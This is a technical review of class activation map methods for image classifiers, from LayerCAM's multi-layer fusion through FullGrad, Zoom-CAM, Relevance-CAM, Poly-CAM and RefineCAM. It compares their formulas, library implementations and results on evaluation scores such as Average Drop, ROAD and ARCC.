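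When a layer's output is a 1×1 grid, LayerCAM computes one number for the whole image. If that number is positive, dividing it by the maximum gives 1, the tanh gives 0.96, and enlarging the map spreads 0.96 over every position. No other map can exceed 0.96 after the same scaling, so one such layer is enough to make the fused heatmap uniform. Software that subtracts the minimum before dividing avoids this because the single value becomes 0, but it then has to handle dividing zero by zero. TorchCAM 0.4.0 fixed a division by zero in the normalisation step, according to ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of torchcam*. By default, TorchCAM uses the last convolutional layer whose output is larger than 1×1, but users who name layers themselves have to check the grid sizes.

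Vision transformers do have positions, but they store them as a list. A typical model splits a 224×224 image into 196 patches of 16×16 pixels and represents each patch by a vector called a token. It adds a class token, from which it computes the class scores. To make a heatmap, the software has to remove the class token and arrange the other 196 tokens in a 14×14 grid. If it removes the last token instead of the class token at the front, every patch moves one place to the right, and the last patch of each row wraps round to the start of the next. MMPretrain has a setting for transformer-like models and another for the number of extra tokens.

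The choice of layer can also leave a transformer's map blank. Tokens exchange information for the last time in the final block's attention step. After that step, only the class token can affect the score, so the gradients at all the patch tokens are zero. The documentation of the pytorch-grad-cam library suggests using the normalisation layer before that step.

### Layers of different sizes

Combining layers with the same grid size adds little detail. ResNet-50's last stage has three blocks, each with a 7×7 output. Merging their maps may bring in different features or reduce noise, but the result still has 49 cells. The same is true of a standard vision transformer, whose blocks all have a 14×14 grid. Swin Transformer merges neighbouring patches as the network gets deeper, so it has several grid sizes to combine.

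A larger grid may contain less new information than its size suggests. Han and colleagues applied LayerCAM to photographs of laser damage on large optical components and found that its maps from VGG-16 were scattered, so that one damage site could break up into several regions. They traced this to max-pooling, which ends each VGG-16 stage by keeping the largest activation in each 2×2 block. In the backward pass, only the cell with the largest activation gets a gradient, and the other three get zero. Han and colleagues conclude that the map from the layer before the pooling is little more than the coarser map with zeros filled in.

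That probably overstates the problem, since each channel's largest activation shows where in the block its feature was strongest, and this may be a different cell for different channels. But the gaps exist, and Han and colleagues fill them by giving all four cells the block's average gradient. ResNet has only one max-pooling layer, near the input, but it has a milder version of the same problem because the shortcut connections between its stages use only one cell in four.

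The layers also have to complement each other. In the laser images, shallow maps marked small damage sites well but only the edges of large ones. Deep maps filled in the large sites but blurred the detail. When Han and colleagues added up the maps of their own variant stage by stage, the boundaries were clearest with the first four stages, and adding the fifth blurred them. Their crops were 128×128 pixels, for which VGG-16's last convolutional grid is 8×8. They compared example images by eye, which doesn't establish that four stages are best in general but does show that the deepest layer is not always worth including.

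### The 2021 experiments and later tests

Jiang and colleagues tested LayerCAM on weakly supervised localisation, weakly supervised segmentation and defect localisation. "Weakly supervised" means that the classifier learned only from image labels. Localisation uses the heatmap to draw a bounding box around the object, while segmentation uses it to trace the object's outline. A finer grid should help most with segmentation. Jiang and colleagues concluded that LayerCAM's maps were more effective and reliable than those of existing methods.

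In *Rethinking Class Activation Maps for Segmentation*, Dong and colleagues compared LayerCAM maps made from one layer with maps made from five, using images of everyday objects (VOC 2012) and surface defects (KSDD2). They turned each heatmap into an outline with Otsu's method, which picks the threshold that best separates the values into two groups. In the table, precision is the share of highlighted pixels that belong to the object, and recall is the share of the object's pixels that the method highlighted.

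| LayerCAM maps | Mean IoU | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| VOC 2012, one layer | 26.14% | 43.41% | 43.0% |
| VOC 2012, five layers | 30.83% | 52.07% | 45.3% |
| KSDD2, one layer | 20.50% | 21.67% | 79.14% |
| KSDD2, five layers | 28.92% | 31.8% | 76.12% |

Using five layers helped on both datasets, mostly by raising precision. On the defect images recall fell slightly, so the whole improvement came from highlighting less of the background. However, Dong and colleagues' formula enlarges the maps and adds them up, without the tanh or the maximum used in the 2021 merging rule. A sum can lower a position's value relative to the rest of the map, which a maximum cannot do, so the results support using several layers but are little evidence for or against the 2021 rule.

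Plain Grad-CAM maps, by contrast, did not improve with more layers. On VOC 2012, even adding up only the three deepest maps gave a score of 22.84%, lower than that of the deepest map alone.

Zhang and colleagues tested localisation on 2,000 ImageNet validation images. A map counted as correct if the box drawn from it, for the network's top class, had an IoU above 0.5 with the true box. They ran Grad-CAM on the last layer and LayerCAM on the last layers of the last three stages. They also tried Grad-CAM maps with their own fusion, which averages and then suppresses low values. The results for ResNet-34 were:

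| Method | Correct boxes | Share of heat inside the true box |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, last layer | 49.87% | 45.62% |
| LayerCAM, three stages | 49.56% | 42.75% |
| Grad-CAM, averaging fusion | 55.01% | 50.99% |

LayerCAM with three stages located objects no better than single-layer Grad-CAM, and its share of heat inside the box was the lowest of the ten methods compared. A low share would be expected if the maximum lets in noise from the shallow layers. In the example images, the LayerCAM maps looked dotted, with stray points in the background.

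The averaging fusion did much better with Grad-CAM maps, which had got worse when Dong and colleagues added them. Suppressing low values may explain the difference, since it directly removes faint background heat. The experiment does not separate the effect of suppression from that of averaging, and Zhang and colleagues were testing their own proposal.

For VGG-19, the paper reports 46.25% correct boxes for LayerCAM against 34.24% for Grad-CAM. But it lists identical localisation figures for LayerCAM and one of the paper's own single-layer variants, on both VGG-19 and DenseNet-201. One set may be a copying error, so the ResNet-34 result is safer to rely on.

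### What libraries do with several layers

Giving a library a list of layers does not necessarily produce LayerCAM's fusion.

| Library | Result for several layers |
|---|---|
| TorchCAM, with LayerCAM | One map per layer; a separate function applies the tanh and merges them |
| TorchCAM, with most other methods | One map per layer; the same function takes the maximum without the tanh |
| pytorch-grad-cam | One map, the average over the layers |
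| tf-keras-vis | LayerCAM accepts only one layer |

TorchCAM returned a single map until version 0.3.0, which introduced LayerCAM and support for several layers at once. The example in its release notes uses the last three stages of ResNet-18, whose grids are 28, 14 and 7 cells wide. The original CAM method still accepts only one layer, because its weights exist only for the layer that feeds the classifier.

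For every method, including its LayerCAM option, pytorch-grad-cam rescales each layer's map, sets negative values to zero, averages the maps and rescales the result. The documentation recommends that users pass several layers if they are unsure which will work best. Averaging then guards against choosing a bad layer, which is a different purpose from LayerCAM's, and the layers need not have different grid sizes.

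For the cat in the earlier example, the wall would reach 56% of the fused map's peak with TorchCAM's LayerCAM and 20% with pytorch-grad-cam's. If a paper states only that it used LayerCAM on three layers, readers can't tell which of these maps it shows.

### Two meanings of "LayerCAM"

The name LayerCAM can mean either the weighting of a single layer or the whole procedure, including fusion. Library descriptions usually give the first meaning. The summary of pytorch-grad-cam on ecosyste.ms, for example, defines LayerCAM as weighting activations by positive gradients at each position and does not mention merging. In tf-keras-vis, LayerCAM uses the last convolutional layer unless the user chooses another. The LayerCAM example in TorchCAM's *Interpretability methods* selects only the last stage of ResNet-18, so the fusion function it then calls receives just one map. At that stage, LayerCAM's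 weighting differs from Grad-CAM's only in dropping the channels with negative weights.

Applied papers sometimes describe LayerCAM as combining several layers but give the formula for a single layer. *VR-FuseNet* (2025), which classifies diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina, describes LayerCAM as using both deep and shallow layers, but its formula covers only one layer, and the paper gives no rule for merging the maps.

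The difference can reverse a comparison. On the KSDD2 defect images, Grad-CAM scored higher than single-layer LayerCAM but lower than the five-layer version.

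## FullGrad, Zoom-CAM, Relevance-CAM and Poly-CAM: other ways to use earlier layers

Between 2019 and 2022, several groups besides Jiang and colleagues tried to get finer heatmaps from a network's earlier layers. FullGrad and Zoom-CAM came before LayerCAM and also use gradients. Relevance-CAM and Poly-CAM replace the gradients, which both papers describe as too noisy in shallow layers.

### FullGrad: adding up the whole score

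In a ReLU network, the pixel values multiplied by their gradients add up to the class score only if there are no biases, the learned constants that filters add to their outputs. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, make the sum exact for networks with biases by giving every bias a share of the score as well:

$$y^c=\sum_p x_p\,\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial x_p}+\sum_m b_m\,\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial b_m}$$

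Here $x_p$ runs over the input values and $b_m$ over the biases. For example, the single-input network $y=3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(2x-1)+0.5$ has a score of 9.5 at $x=2$. The gradient for $x$ is 6, so the input contributes 12. The inner bias of −1 has a gradient of 3 and contributes −3, and the outer bias contributes 0.5. Batch normalisation, which recentres and rescales each channel, also adds an implicit bias. Srinivas and Fleuret found that these implicit biases are often much larger than the explicit ones.

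The FullGrad paper calls a set of importance values complete if the values and the input together determine the score. The terms of its formula, called full-gradients, are complete because they add up to the score.

Within a small region of possible images, a ReLU network behaves like one fixed linear function, so it is reasonable to require that the importance values depend only on that function. An ordinary heatmap cannot always meet this requirement and also be complete, because a linear function of $D$ pixels has $D$ weights and a constant, while the heatmap has only $D$ values.

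Integrated gradients, an older method that adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, can assign more importance to an input that affects the score less. Srinivas and Fleuret give an example with two inputs where the score is $3x_1+x_2$ when both inputs are above 1 and follows another rule otherwise. At (4, 4), the method assigns 10 to the first input and 6 to the second. At (1.5, 1.5), it assigns them 2.5 and 3.5, although the score is still three times as sensitive to the first input. Full-gradients avoid this problem because they contain more numbers than the image has pixels.

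### What the FullGrad heatmap loses

To draw a heatmap, Srinivas and Fleuret have to reduce all these numbers to one per pixel. A channel adds the same bias at every cell, so its share of the score splits into a grid: the bias times the gradient at each cell, taken before the ReLU. FullGrad takes the absolute values of each grid, rescales them to run from 0 to 1 and enlarges the grid to the size of the image. It then adds up the grids of all channels in all convolutional layers, along with a grid for the pixels themselves. Writing $\psi$ for the three processing steps, $b^{l,k}$ for the bias of channel $k$ in layer $l$ and $G^{l,k}$ for its gradients, the map is

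$$S=\psi\big(x\odot\nabla_x y^c\big)+\sum_l\sum_k\psi\big(b^{l,k}\,G^{l,k}\big)$$

The processed values no longer add up to the score. The unprocessed values would, apart from the biases of fully connected layers, which have no position in the image. Taking absolute values makes evidence against the class increase the map's values, so contributions of 4 and −4 at the same cell reinforce each other instead of cancelling.

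Rescaling then gives every channel the same peak, whether it contributed 10 to the score or 0.01. VGG-16 has 4,224 channels in its convolutional layers, 73% of them in the last two stages, so the number of channels in a stage strongly affects how much heat it adds. As the formula stands, rescaling also cancels the size of the bias, because the bias multiplies the whole grid by a constant. An intermediate layer therefore contributes only the size of its gradients, whereas LayerCAM uses the activations and ignores negative gradients.

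The best processing for FullGrad depends on the test, so Srinivas and Fleuret advise users to choose it to suit the application. In one test, they tried to turn a handwritten 8 into a 3 by erasing pixels, which requires separating the evidence for the two digits. The standard FullGrad map did badly. A version that only enlarged the grids and kept their signs did much better, but it did worse on the two main tests.

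In one of their main tests of FullGrad, Srinivas and Fleuret blacked out the least important pixels of ImageNet photographs and measured the change in a VGG-16's output. They had first removed the most important pixels, as is usual, but several methods then did about as well as random removal, because scattered black pixels confuse the network wherever they fall. When they removed the least important pixels instead, the output changed least with FullGrad's maps, out of five methods that included Grad-CAM. In the other test, they removed the most important pixels from CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs, and retrained a classifier on what was left. Accuracy fell furthest with FullGrad's maps. They published both results as curves, without exact numbers.

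### Zoom-CAM: almost LayerCAM, a year earlier

Shi, Khademi and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom-CAM*, wanted heatmaps precise enough to replace hand-drawn outlines when training a segmentation network. They noted that pooling can erase small objects before the last layer. The formula in the paper is hard to interpret because it takes gradients with respect to a sum over channels, but a poster by Shi and colleagues states it plainly:

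$$L^c_{ij}=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\frac1Z\sum_k\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\,A^k_{ij}\Big)$$

Apart from the constant $1/Z$, this is HiResCAM's map, so it differs from LayerCAM's only in keeping the negative gradients.

Like LayerCAM, Zoom-CAM also merges its maps by keeping the highest rescaled value at each position, but it has no tanh step. Shi and colleagues considered averaging but found it smoothed the map too much. They merged maps from all 13 convolutional layers of VGG-16, whereas LayerCAM uses one layer per stage.

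On the ImageNet validation set, Zoom-CAM had a top-1 localisation error of 59.11%, against 61.95% for Grad-CAM. The top-5 error fell from 52.35% to 48.64%. Both methods used the same classifier, which misclassified 31.87% of the images, and those images count as top-1 errors however good the heatmap is. Among the correctly classified images, the bounding box was wrong in 40.0% of cases with Zoom-CAM and 44.2% with Grad-CAM.

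Some of this gain may come from the threshold rather than the extra layers. Shi and colleagues drew Zoom-CAM's boxes at 25% of the map's maximum and Grad-CAM's at 15%, and they don't report results for both methods at the same threshold. A higher threshold makes sense for a map that keeps the highest value across 13 layers, but using different thresholds makes the comparison harder to interpret.

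Adding layers one at a time kept reducing the error, with the largest improvement coming from the last two layers. The last layer also worked best alone. Most of the benefit therefore came from deep layers, and the very fine grids near the input contributed less.

For segmentation, Shi and colleagues used a ResNet-50 trained on PASCAL VOC 2012. Zoom-CAM's outlines had a mean IoU of 38.8%, compared with 38.2% for the next best method and 37.1% for Grad-CAM. They also used the maps to train IRNet, an existing segmentation system, which had a mean IoU of 64.6% with Zoom-CAM and 63.5% with ordinary CAM. All these tests measure how well a map marks the object. Shi and colleagues left to future work whether the map reflects how the network reached its prediction.

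### Relevance-CAM: replacing the gradients

Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017), in *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, found that gradients in ordinary feedforward networks increasingly resemble white noise as the networks get deeper. Residual networks, which have shortcut connections between layers, greatly reduce the problem. Lee, Kim and colleagues, who proposed *Relevance-CAM*, draw on this work to argue that Grad-CAM cannot use such noisy gradients to identify which channels of a shallow layer matter.

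They also object that a gradient measures how sensitive the score is to an activation, not how much the activation contributed to it. This objection applies to Grad-CAM's channel weights, which ignore the size of the activations. It is weaker against LayerCAM, which multiplies each gradient by the activation at the same cell before summing.

Relevance-CAM takes its weights from layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that passes the class score backwards and divides it among the units of each layer. A unit $j$ with relevance $R_j$ shares it among its inputs in proportion to their positive contributions:

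$$R_i=\sum_j\frac{x_i w^+_{ij}}{\sum_{i'}x_{i'}w^+_{i'j}}\,R_j$$

Here $x_i$ is the activation of input $i$, and $w^+_{ij}$ is its weight to unit $j$, or zero if that weight is negative. Suppose a unit with relevance 6 has inputs with activations 2, 1 and 3 and weights 1, 4 and −2. The positive contributions are 2, 4 and 0, so the inputs receive relevance 2, 4 and 0. The total stays at 6. A small change in the image changes the shares only gradually, whereas a gradient can change abruptly.

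This rule alone produces similar maps for different classes. Lee and colleagues therefore start with the class score $y^c$ at the target class and $-y^c/(N-1)$ at each of the other $N-1$ classes, so that features common to many classes tend to cancel out. At the chosen layer, they add up the relevance of each channel over all cells and use the total as the channel's weight:

$$\alpha^c_k=\sum_{i,j}R^k_{ij},\qquad L^c_{ij}=\sum_k\alpha^c_kA^k_{ij}$$

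Like Grad-CAM, Relevance-CAM has one weight per channel and makes its map from a single layer. It needs only one forward and one backward pass. Lee and colleagues measured 0.031 seconds per image, against 16.67 seconds for Score-CAM, which uses no gradients. Score-CAM is slower because it runs the network once for every channel, masking the image with that channel's feature map and taking the resulting class probability as the channel's weight.

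In the main test, Lee and colleagues kept the half of each image with the highest heatmap values, masked the rest and measured the relative drop in the class probability, counting increases as zero. They used 2,000 ImageNet photographs, restricted to those the network classified correctly.

| Average drop (%), lower is better | ResNet-50, 28×28 | ResNet-50, 7×7 | VGG-16, 28×28 | VGG-16, 7×7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
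| Grad-CAM | 74.91 | 23.13 | 85.43 | 23.15 |
| Score-CAM | 56.59 | 21.89 | 76.11 | 21.22 |
| Relevance-CAM | 39.02 | 21.53 | 72.25 | 22.42 |

The methods perform almost equally at the last layer but differ widely on the finer grid, where Relevance-CAM is best. Relevance-CAM also located objects better in shallow layers. On ResNet-50's 56×56 grid, its map had an IoU of 0.30 with the object's bounding box, compared with 0.12 for Grad-CAM, while both reached 0.34 at the last layer.

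But broken gradients cannot be the only reason that shallow maps fail, because Score-CAM doesn't use gradients and its maps also got much worse on the finer grid. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the way Score-CAM scores each channel in isolation. On VGG-16, even Relevance-CAM lost 72% of the class probability. They conclude that VGG-16's intermediate layers extract little information about the class, while ResNet-50's extract a good deal.

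For ResNet-50, they support this with a photograph of a zebra and an elephant, in which Relevance-CAM separated the two animals even in the first stage. They argue that one weight per channel cannot add information about position, so the separation must already exist in the feature maps. That is sound, but a channel that responds to stripes, which are a texture rather than a class, would be enough to pick out the zebra. In another example, the first-stage map for "magpie" also marked the bar the bird was sitting on.

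### Whether LayerCAM's separate weights answer the objection

Lee and colleagues did not test LayerCAM, but Qiu, Jin and Zhang did when they introduced their own method, FG-CAM, in *Empowering CAM-Based Methods with Capability to Generate Fine-Grained and High-Faithfulness Explanations*.

FG-CAM starts with the last convolutional layer, where channel weights work well. It multiplies each feature map by its Grad-CAM or Score-CAM weight, then passes the resulting values back one layer at a time with the same relevance rule, so that each activation in the earlier layer receives a share according to its contribution. The grid becomes finer each time the values pass back through a layer that had shrunk it. FG-CAM adds up the channels only at the chosen layer. It keeps a value for every cell, whereas Relevance-CAM reduces the relevance of each channel to one number.

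Qiu and colleagues compared the methods on a VGG-16 with batch normalisation, again keeping half of each image but blurring the rest.

| Average drop (%), lower is better | 14×14 | 28×28 | 56×56 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 44.53 | 72.89 | 83.80 |
| Score-CAM | 32.63 | 51.24 | 57.06 |
| LayerCAM | 24.25 | 27.32 | 30.76 |
| FG-CAM, starting from Grad-CAM | 18.69 | 19.55 | 19.65 |

LayerCAM and Grad-CAM use the same gradients here, so most of Grad-CAM's failure on fine grids must come from averaging them. If the gradients were close to white noise, weighting each cell separately would have made the map worse, but LayerCAM closes 83% of the gap between Grad-CAM and FG-CAM on the 56×56 grid. The difference between the insertion and deletion scores shows a similar pattern, at 0.06 for Grad-CAM, 0.43 for LayerCAM and 0.49 for FG-CAM.

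Part of the objection still holds. LayerCAM's results get steadily worse in shallower layers while FG-CAM's hardly change, as would be expected if gradient noise accumulated. VGG-16 also has only 16 layers with weights, and if the argument about broken gradients is right, the problem should be worse in deeper networks without shortcuts.

The LayerCAM result also casts doubt on Lee and colleagues' conclusion about VGG-16. On the same 28×28 layer where Relevance-CAM lost 72% of the class probability, LayerCAM lost 27%. Blurring was the milder treatment, but it reduced Grad-CAM's loss only from 85% to 73%, so it probably explains little of the difference. The layer contains enough information for a useful map if the weights can vary by position. But those weights depend on how the later layers use each activation, so a good LayerCAM map from a shallow layer does not prove that the network has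 already recognised the object at that layer.

FG-CAM's own results show no benefit from increasing the resolution from 14×14 to 56×56. The finer grid has 16 times as many cells, yet the average drop rose slightly. Removing half of an image may be too crude a test to detect a benefit from finer detail.

Qiu and colleagues also tried removing noise before the first backward step by keeping only the strongest 10% of the patterns that a singular value decomposition finds in the weighted feature maps. On the 56×56 grid, this raised the share of heat inside the object's bounding box from 51% to 65% and changed the insertion and deletion results little.

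### Poly-CAM: refining the deep map step by step

Englebert, Cornu and De Vleeschouwer, in *Poly-CAM*, let the deepest layer decide roughly where the heat goes and use shallower layers only to sharpen it. They start from the map of the last convolutional layer. At each step they enlarge the current map to the next finer grid and multiply it by that layer's own map, after dividing the latter by its local average:

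$$P_l=\frac{M_l}{U(\overline{M_l})}\odot U(P_{l+1})$$

$M_l$ is the map of layer $l$, which uses one weight per channel. $\overline{M_l}$ contains the averages of $M_l$ over blocks the size of one cell of the deeper layer, and $U$ enlarges a grid.

Suppose a deep cell with heat 8 covers four shallow cells with values 3, 1, 0 and 0. Their average is 1, so, ignoring interpolation, the refined cells get 24, 8, 0 and 0, which still average 8. Now suppose a background cell with heat 0.5 covers a strong edge, with shallow values 30, 10, 0 and 0. Their average is 10, so the refined cells get only 1.5, 0.5, 0 and 0. Even a strong edge can't take heat from other parts of the image. LayerCAM instead keeps the highest value, so the same edge could become one of the hottest places in its fused map.

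Without the division by the local average, the maps shrank to a few high-contrast details, such as eyes and beaks, and sometimes highlighted other objects.

Englebert and colleagues compute the channel weights by masking, as Score-CAM does, which takes at least one run of the network per channel. They either keep only the part of the image where the channel is active and record the class probability, or hide that part and record how much the probability falls. A third version combines the two measurements. Hiding brought out more of the background. In one photograph, part of a mountain counted towards "barn". They suggest that context is not enough to identify an object, but that removing it still lowers the class probability.

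They compared the methods on 2,000 ImageNet images. The table gives the insertion score minus the deletion score, for the combined version of Poly-CAM.

| Method | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, last layer | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| LayerCAM, one layer per grid size | 0.44 | 0.35 |
| Zoom-CAM, all layers or blocks | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| Poly-CAM, one layer per grid size | 0.46 | 0.39 |

Poly-CAM did slightly better than Zoom-CAM on ResNet-50 but not on VGG-16. LayerCAM improved on Grad-CAM only on VGG-16. Zoom-CAM did slightly better than LayerCAM on both networks. One might expect this if keeping the negative gradients helps to explain the score, but Zoom-CAM also used more layers. The scaling differed too. Englebert and colleagues applied LayerCAM's recommended scaling only to the two shallowest layers, which strengthens their heat relative to that of the deep layers.

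They also checked how much each extra layer contributed, using the same score:

| Shallowest layer used | VGG-16, Poly-CAM | VGG-16, that layer alone | ResNet-50, Poly-CAM | ResNet-50, that layer alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deepest | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Second deepest | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| Third | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Fourth | 0.45 | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.27 |
| Fifth | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.39 | 0.22 |

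On VGG-16, adding one layer provided most of the improvement, much as in Zoom-CAM's experiments. On ResNet-50, an unmerged map from the second-deepest layer scored as high as the five-layer Poly-CAM. A single layer with a 14×14 grid may therefore be a stronger baseline than the last layer, which most papers use.

Englebert and colleagues also measured how much the heatmaps changed when they added small random changes to the images, a test relevant to the noise in LayerCAM's gradients. LayerCAM's maps were less stable than Grad-CAM's, with scores of 0.094 on VGG-16 and 0.059 on ResNet-50, roughly 1.5 and 2.8 times Grad-CAM's scores. They were far more stable than maps made by multiplying the input pixels by their gradients, which scored 0.61 and 0.72.

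Englebert and colleagues think visual inspection is the best way to compare methods, because the insertion and deletion tests create unnatural images. They judged that Poly-CAM picked out the spots of a salamander and the bone fragments in an X-ray of a fracture, while LayerCAM and Zoom-CAM looked noisier. Poly-CAM also passed the weight randomisation test on VGG-16, as its maps lost their connection to the class soon after randomisation began at the last layer. This test matters because maps can look good and still mislead, as they did with Guided Grad-CAM.

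## RefineCAM: multiplying shallow maps by deeper ones

Poly-CAM divides each shallow map by its local average before multiplying it by the deeper map. RefineCAM, introduced in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026), leaves out the division and just multiplies the maps. It works with LayerCAM or any other method that makes one map per layer.

### A pixel has to pass every layer

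The user chooses a shallow layer $l$ and some deeper ones. RefineCAM makes a map $M_{l'}$ for each of these layers, enlarges it to the size of the image by bilinear interpolation (written $U$), and multiplies all the maps pixel by pixel:

$$R_l=\prod_{l'\ge l}U(M_{l'})$$

RefineCAM multiplies the maps from different layers and rescales the result to run from 0 to 1. A pixel gets a high value only if it is high in every layer's map, which Domeniconi and colleagues compare to a logical AND. LayerCAM combines layers by taking the maximum at each pixel, which is closer to a logical OR.

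Suppose three layers give these values at three pixels in a photograph of a bird:

| Pixel | Shallow | Middle | Deep | Sum | Maximum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beak | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 2.6 | 0.9 | 0.648 |
| Branch | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.018 |
| Tail | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 0 |

The shallow layer responds to the sharp edge of the branch, but the deeper layers barely respond to it. Taking the maximum of the maps makes the branch as hot as the beak. Adding the maps gives the branch 46% of the beak's heat, and multiplying them gives it less than 3%.

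Multiplying the maps erases the tail. Two layers mark it strongly, but the deep layer has a 0 there, so the product is 0 whatever the other maps contain. Domeniconi and colleagues acknowledge that RefineCAM can't recover regions that the original maps omit. Low values do almost as much damage as zeros, since a pixel at half strength in each of four maps gets a product of only 0.06.

Multiplication has a practical advantage over the other two rules because it doesn't require balancing the layers first. Doubling every value in one map doubles the whole product, and the final rescaling cancels the change, so it doesn't matter that shallow maps have low values overall.

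Multiplying a coarse map by a fine one goes back to Selvaraju and colleagues, who used it for Guided Grad-CAM. In the earlier example for *Poly-CAM*, leaving out the division would raise the strongest background edge from 1.5 to 15, compared with 24 for the object. RefineCAM relies on the other deep layers to reduce the values at such edges further.

### Trivial maps that fool simple scores

To test whether RefineCAM improves heatmaps, Domeniconi and colleagues needed a score for ordinary photographs, where the correct map is unknown. A common choice is Average Drop, the loss of class probability that Lee and colleagues measured for Relevance-CAM. The version used here multiplies the photograph by the heatmap instead of masking half of it.

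Poppi, Cornia and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability*, showed that an uninformative map can do well on this score. They built Fake-CAM, a map that is 1 everywhere except at one corner pixel. Multiplying a photograph by this map barely changes it, so the probability hardly falls. On VGG-16, Fake-CAM had an Average Drop of 0.15%, compared with 26.13% for Score-CAM, the best of the five real methods.

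Poppi and colleagues therefore combined Average Drop with two other measures. Complexity is the average value of the map, so it is low if the map highlights little. Coherency is the correlation between the map and a second map made from the masked photograph. Their score, ADCC, is the harmonic mean of Coherency, 1 − Complexity and 1 − Average Drop. A harmonic mean is close to 0 if any of the values being averaged is, so Fake-CAM, with a Complexity of 100%, scores about 0.

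But a slightly less crude fake also scores well on ADCC. Domeniconi and colleagues set one pixel to 0, one to 1 and the rest to 0.5, and called the result HalfCAM. Multiplying by this map just dims the photograph, and a network can usually still classify a dim photograph. With no drop in probability and perfect Coherency, its ADCC would be 3/(1 + 2 + 1) = 0.75, the same score Poppi and colleagues measured for Grad-CAM on ResNet-50. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, HalfCAM did about as well as real methods on both Average Drop and ADCC.

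Domeniconi and colleagues closed this loophole by replacing Average Drop with ROAD, a test introduced in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022). ROAD removes the hottest pixels from one copy of the image and the coolest pixels from another, then compares the class probabilities. If the map is right, removing the hottest pixels lowers the probability more. Domeniconi and colleagues average the difference after removing 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the pixels. HalfCAM ranks almost none of the pixels above others, so the two copies lose pixels that matter about equally and the difference is close to 0.

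ROAD fills the gaps with a noisy blend of the surrounding pixels, because the shape of a visible gap can reveal the class. Rong and colleagues give the example of a classifier that must tell whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. If the object is blacked out and the classifier is retrained, it can predict the side from the position of the black patch. Hiding the gaps also let them skip the retraining, which cut computation by up to 99%.

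The new composite score is called ARCC:

$$\mathrm{ARCC}=3\left(\frac{1}{\text{Coherency}}+\frac{1}{1-\text{Complexity}}+\frac{1}{\text{ROAD}}\right)^{-1}$$

Domeniconi and colleagues kept the other two parts because ROAD depends only on the order of the pixels. They demonstrated this by raising every value of a Grad-CAM++ map to the power 1/8, which turns 0.1 into 0.75. The new map highlighted most of the picture, but the ROAD score stayed at 0.71 because the order of the pixels hadn't changed, while ARCC fell from 0.83 to 0.63.

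### Six shapes on *Where's Waldo?* pages

Domeniconi and colleagues then tested the scores themselves on synthetic pictures for which they could specify the correct map. Each picture shows a filled or empty circle, square or triangle against a crowded scene from the *Where's Waldo?* books. The shapes vary in colour, size, angle and position, and some are very small. All six classes use the same set of backgrounds, so the class can't be inferred from the background, and the test pictures use scenes that don't appear in the training pictures. The networks still classified about 99% of the test pictures correctly, so they must have relied on the shapes, and the correct map is therefore the shape itself.

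This is a good approximation, though it isn't exact. A network might recognise a triangle from one corner and ignore the rest. To tell an empty circle from a filled one, it has to look inside the outline, where the empty circle has only background.

They made maps with ten methods on four networks, taking the CAM-type maps from the end of the shallowest stage. They computed each map's cosine similarity to the correct map, which is 1 if the two are proportional and 0 if they do not overlap. They then correlated each score with this similarity. ARCC had the highest correlation and Average Drop the lowest.

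They repeated the exercise on FunnyBirds, an existing collection of artificial birds with removable parts. It has its own quality score, based partly on how the network's output changes when a part is removed. Average Drop again came last, but here ARCC was no better than ROAD alone.

Object size may explain the difference between the two data sets. Cosine similarity strongly favours compact maps when the target is small. A map that covers the shape completely but spreads its heat evenly over 25 times the shape's area has a similarity of only 0.2. A score with a term for compactness will therefore do well on such pictures. FunnyBirds uses a different standard, and the extra terms brought no clear benefit there.

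### Results on ImageNet

The main experiment used 1,000 ImageNet photographs and four networks. VGG11 is a shorter version of VGG-16. ConvNeXt-Tiny is a convolutional network with design ideas taken from transformers, and Swin-Tiny is a small Swin Transformer. The table shows the mean ARCC of maps from each network's shallowest layer, before and after they are multiplied by the deeper maps.

| Network | LayerCAM | LayerCAM, refined | Grad-CAM++ | Grad-CAM++, refined |
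|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG11 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| ResNet18 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Swin-Tiny | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.07 |

Refinement helped LayerCAM a little on the three convolutional networks and hurt it slightly on Swin-Tiny. Grad-CAM++ gained much more on the convolutional networks, probably because its single weight per channel leaves more background heat for the deeper maps to suppress. On ResNet18, LayerCAM's map from the shallowest layer alone scored 0.52, about the same as the refined Grad-CAM++ map.

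The scores vary widely between photographs. LayerCAM's standard deviations range from 0.25 to 0.37, several times its largest gain. With 1,000 photographs, the means are still precise to within about 0.01, so the gain of 0.06 on ConvNeXt-Tiny is unlikely to be due to chance, but the gain of 0.01 on VGG11 could easily be. The averages are a poor guide to whether refinement will help on a single photograph.

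On Swin-Tiny, refinement made four of the five CAM-type methods worse. ShapleyCAM, for example, fell from 0.28 to 0.09. Only Score-CAM improved, from 0.41 to 0.50, and it is the only one of the five that doesn't use gradients. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 heatmap methods on eight networks and found that rankings from convolutional networks do not reliably carry over to transformers. It reports that gradient-based methods deteriorate on Swin because Swin computes attention within small windows, which restricts how gradients pass between distant patches. If the deeper gradient-based maps are poor for this reason, multiplying by them would erase correct heat from the shallower maps. This is a guess, because the paper tested neither LayerCAM nor RefineCAM.

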